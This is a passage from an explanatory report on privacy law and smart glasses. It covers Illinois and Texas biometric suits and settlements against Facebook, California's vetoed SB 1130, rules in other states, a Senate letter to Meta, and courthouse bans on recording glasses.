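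Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act is powerful because people can sue under it themselves. They can claim $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one, or their actual losses if those are higher. In 2019, the Illinois Supreme Court ruled that they do not have to show any harm beyond the violation itself.

In 2023, the same court held that every scan was a separate violation. Under that ruling, someone who sat opposite the glasses for 40 minutes and appeared in 480 photos could have claimed $480,000, even at the lower rate. The legislature changed the law in 2024, so repeated scans of one person by the same company using the same method now count as one violation. Liability still grows with the number of people scanned, so glasses that scanned 500 strangers in a day without a release could expose whoever is responsible to claims of $500,000.

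Meta would probably argue that it collects nothing if the faceprints stay on the wearer's phone. An Illinois appeals court accepted a similar argument in *Barnett v. Apple* in 2022, because Apple's devices stored their owners' fingerprint and face data only on the devices themselves. But those owners had chosen to scan themselves. In 2020, a federal judge refused to dismiss a suit over Apple's photo app, which groups pictures by the faces in them, including the faces of people other than the device's owner. That app is more like NameTag, so Meta could not count on *Barnett*.

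The act applies to individuals as well as companies, so the wearer could be liable even if Meta was not. Few people would sue a friend for wearing the glasses, though, and strangers nearby would not know whom to sue.

People whom the software does not recognise face another obstacle. Clayton Zellmer, who had never used Facebook, sued because it had scanned his face in photos uploaded by friends. In 2024, a federal appeals court ruled against him, reasoning that the numbers Facebook had computed could not identify him and so were not biometric data under the Illinois act. Meta could make the same argument about the couple if the glasses found no match and deleted their faceprints at once. The argument would be much weaker for the software Buchodi tested, which saved unmatched faces. The court's reasoning is nearly the opposite of the EDPB's position on the hotel that scans every guest to find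 its VIPs.

### What face tagging cost Facebook

Meta's Facebook began using facial recognition in 2010, according to EPIC (2026). When someone uploaded a photo, the software compared the faces in it with stored faceprints of that person's friends and suggested names to tag. Users could turn the suggestions off, but Facebook did not ask for their written consent first.

Illinois users sued Facebook in 2015. Facebook argued that nobody had suffered a real injury, but a federal appeals court rejected that argument in 2019. In January 2020, the company agreed to pay $550 million. The judge, James Donato, doubted that this was enough, and in July the company raised its offer to $650 million. Donato approved the settlement in February 2021, though some accounts give the earlier figure of $550 million.

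The class had about 6.9 million members, so at $1,000 each Facebook could have owed $6.9 billion. It paid a little over 9% of that. About 1.6 million people claimed a share and received just under $400 each, a large payment for a privacy class action.

On November 2, 2021, Facebook announced that it would shut down its facial recognition system and delete more than a billion people's faceprints. It cited public concern and the lack of clear rules, but said it still saw a use for the technology. The Illinois case probably influenced the decision, although Facebook did not give it as a reason.

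Texas sued three months later, in February 2022, over a feature that Facebook had already abandoned. The state's law forbids capturing a record of someone's face geometry for a commercial purpose without first informing them and getting their consent, which need not be in writing. Only the attorney general can sue, for up to $25,000 per violation. Meta settled on July 30, 2024, for $1.4 billion, payable over five years, without admitting wrongdoing.

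The Texas total was more than twice the Illinois one. Illinois residents can sue for themselves, but Texans depend on an elected official to bring a case. The Texas money went to the state, not to the people whose faces Facebook had scanned.

Together the settlements cost $2.05 billion, less than five days of Meta's revenue in 2024. A cost of that size would not stop Meta from launching a product it considered essential, but it does give the company a strong reason to keep facial recognition switched off in Illinois and Texas, or to avoid holding faceprints itself. The local encryption Bosworth promised would do the latter.

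A 2019 settlement with the FTC, which included a $5 billion penalty, also requires Meta to get users' express consent before using facial recognition in ways that go materially beyond what it has told them. This requirement could matter if Meta computed faceprints for the glasses from Facebook photos, but it does little to protect people who have never had an account.

### California's vetoed bill

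California came close to regulating the light itself. Senate Bill 1130, by State Senator Eloise Gómez Reyes, passed the Assembly by 57 votes to 14 and the Senate by 29 to 10. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 30, 2026. The final text, reproduced on GovBuddy's *SB 1130* (2026), contained four main rules:

- Nobody could use a wearable device to capture sound or video of people without their explicit consent in parts of a business where they reasonably expect privacy.
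- Nobody could disable a device's recording indicator.
- Nobody could sell or buy technology made mainly for disabling one.
- From January 1, 2028, every wearable recording device on sale would need an indicator prominent enough to alert "a reasonable person in the vicinity".

Breaking either of the first two rules could have brought a fine of up to $1,500, up to a year in jail, or both. Knowingly breaking the sales rules would have carried a civil penalty of up to $2,500. Individuals could not have sued under the new criminal provisions.

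A press release on the California State Senate website described a rule requiring consent before a wearable device records anyone "inside a place of business". But the rule's final text covered only areas where people expect privacy, such as a changing room, and probably did not cover a café table.

The rule on prominence might have affected Meta more than the ban on tampering. The Hamburg investigation and HateAid's survey both cast doubt on how well the present light warns people. A blinking light hardly alerts a reasonable person who does not know what it means.

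The bill would have done much less about continuous sensing. Its definition of "capture" excluded temporary processing of sound or video that the device neither stores nor sends to another person. It might not have covered glasses that turned speech into text on the wearer's phone and then deleted the sound, even if the wearer kept the text for years. The definition also mentioned only "sound or video", so it was unclear whether it covered taking a photo every few seconds.

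*Newsom agrees smart glasses need privacy rules* (Sataua, 2026) reported that Governor Newsom accepted that invasive uses of the glasses "demand a legislative response". His first objection was that the bill would also cover smartwatches and other everyday devices. This objection is fair, because the definition included any worn device that can record or transmit sound, apart from ordinary wireless headphones and a few other exceptions, so it would cover a watch that takes phone calls. Lawmakers could fix this by limiting the bill to devices with cameras, though that would leave out Meta's audio glasses.

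Newsom's other objection is weaker. *Newsom vetoes measure that would have penalized the use of smart glasses* (Austin, 2026) reports his point that California already forbids recording people without consent in private spaces. TechNet, a trade association whose members include Meta, had made a similar argument. This is a good reason to drop the bill's consent rule, but the bill would also have required a recording light and forbidden disabling it, which existing recording laws do not do.

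Both votes exceeded the two-thirds of seats needed to override a veto, but overrides are rare. The legislature's two-year session ended on November 30, so another attempt would need a new bill. Reyes's office did not tell Sataua whether the senator planned one.

### Other states

In 2026, Louisiana passed a law requiring anyone who records an in-person conversation to notify everyone in it. Previously, one person's consent was enough and the others did not need to know. State Representative Laurie Schlegel's House Bill 410, which became the law, originally required everyone's consent, but a committee changed this to notification, according to the Louisiana Illuminator's *Rise of ‘manfluencers’ leads Louisiana to propose update* (2026). People recorded without notice can sue for damages, with some exceptions. Before the bill's final passage, Audacy reported that these covered public meetings,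 emergencies and evidence of a crime.

The wording of Louisiana's law suits continuous sensing better than that of California's bill. The findings in the Louisiana State Legislature's *RS 9:2790.1* refer to conversations being "recorded or transcribed", so a system that kept only the text would still be within the law's purpose. But the findings concern people in a "direct conversation", so the colleague in the café should get notice, while the couple at the next table probably would not.

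In October, a Pennsylvania House committee advanced a bill that would require a visible recording indicator. According to Sataua, it would also prohibit the glasses from using a non-user's biometric data to identify that person. Read literally, this would ban even glasses that recognised only friends who had agreed, which is the most useful version of the feature for a blind wearer. An exception for people who have given explicit consent would solve that.

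LexisNexis reports that Utah enacted House Bill 42, which deals with schools. In September 2025, the Massachusetts Senate unanimously passed a general privacy bill that would restrict what companies do with sensitive data, including face scans. It would apply to Meta whichever device took the picture, but would do less about a wearer who films someone and posts the clip.

### The senators' letter

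At the end of October 2026, two Democratic senators, Ron Wyden of Oregon and Edward Markey of Massachusetts, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. Yildirim dates the letter to Thursday, October 29, and Law360's *Meta Faces Senate Inquiry Over AI Glasses Privacy Risks* dates the start of the inquiry to the same day. Cole (2026), in *Senators Demand Meta Answer for 'Pervert Glasses' Following 404 Media Investigation*, reports that the letter was sent on Wednesday.

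The senators allege that Meta had identified the risks to bystanders before it launched its first glasses in 2021, but still released a product "tailor-made for invading the privacy of its users and bystanders". They cite a 404 Media investigation into men who filmed themselves entering massage parlours and soliciting the workers for sex. They also object to the human review of intimate footage, which is already the subject of a lawsuit. They argue that a person may knowingly ask for a service that needs human review, but most bystanders have not done so and therefore cannot have agreed to let strangers view their images to train AI.

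Wyden and Markey want to know whether Meta assessed the risk of voyeurism before releasing the glasses, what safeguards it has, which images it uses for training, and whether people can have data about them deleted. They and a third senator had already asked about deleting biometric data in their March 17 letter, which requested answers by April 6, according to Capitol Releases. They asked again, which suggests they had not received a satisfactory reply.

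*Senators send stern letter to Meta over privacy risks* (Mangalam, 2026) reported that Meta had until November 25 to reply to the two senators. No answer had been reported by early December. Missing the deadline carries no penalty, because two senators cannot compel a company to reply, though a committee could by issuing a subpoena. The most valuable document to obtain would be the assessment Meta made before the 2021 launch, if it exists in writing, because it would show which risks the company expected and which safeguards it considered and rejected.

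### Bans in courts and other places

Since March 30, 2026, Philadelphia's courts have banned glasses that can record, including prescription pairs. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the ban is meant to protect witnesses and jurors from intimidation. Violators could face contempt charges, arrest and prosecution, according to 6abc's *Philadelphia Courts implement ban on smart/META AI eyeglasses* (2026).

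New York State followed on July 20 with a ban on smart glasses in court facilities. *Prohibition Against Smart Glasses in Court Facilities* (Barry, 2026) covers eyewear or headwear that lets the user record video or audio, so it includes Meta's model without a camera. The ban applies to lawyers, witnesses and court employees as well as visitors. Eyecare Business (2026) reported that anyone who arrives with a pair must hand it to uniformed staff for safekeeping.

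The East Hampton Star (2026) reported that the ban affects 1,240 courts, though several courts can share a courthouse. The newspaper also called the ban the first of its kind. It may be the first statewide ban, but Philadelphia's began almost four months earlier.

A ban on bringing the glasses into a courthouse, unlike a ban on recording, lets a guard who finds them at the door act before a juror's face is on video, without having to prove that anyone was filming.

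The guard still has to spot the smart glasses. Suppose 1,000 people enter a courthouse in a day, 300 wearing ordinary glasses and 10 wearing smart glasses. A guard who spots 90% of the smart glasses and mistakes 5% of the ordinary ones for smart glasses will stop 24 people, 15 of them wearing ordinary glasses. That is tolerable because checking the frame for a camera lens takes a few seconds. But one person wearing smart glasses still gets in, and that person may be the one who tried hardest to hide them.

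Prescription lenses make the rule harder to follow, because a short-sighted witness who hands over the only pair they brought may be unable to read a document or identify a defendant across the room. A sign from the New York State Unified Court System's *No Smart Glasses* (2026) tells people with prescription smart glasses to bring a regular pair. This works for those who know about the rule and can afford two pairs. Courts could print the warning on every summons. They would probably also have to consider exceptions for blind people who use the glasses to read, since federal disability law requires public bodies to make reasonable adjustments.

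A gym, clinic or café can also forbid the glasses, as the Dutch regulator has urged venue owners to do. These places have no guard at the door, though, and their staff may not recognise the glasses. Most of the people who comply will be wearers who read the sign and had no plan to film anyone secretly. The rule still gives staff a reason to ask a wearer to take the glasses off or leave, without first arguing about whether the camera was on.
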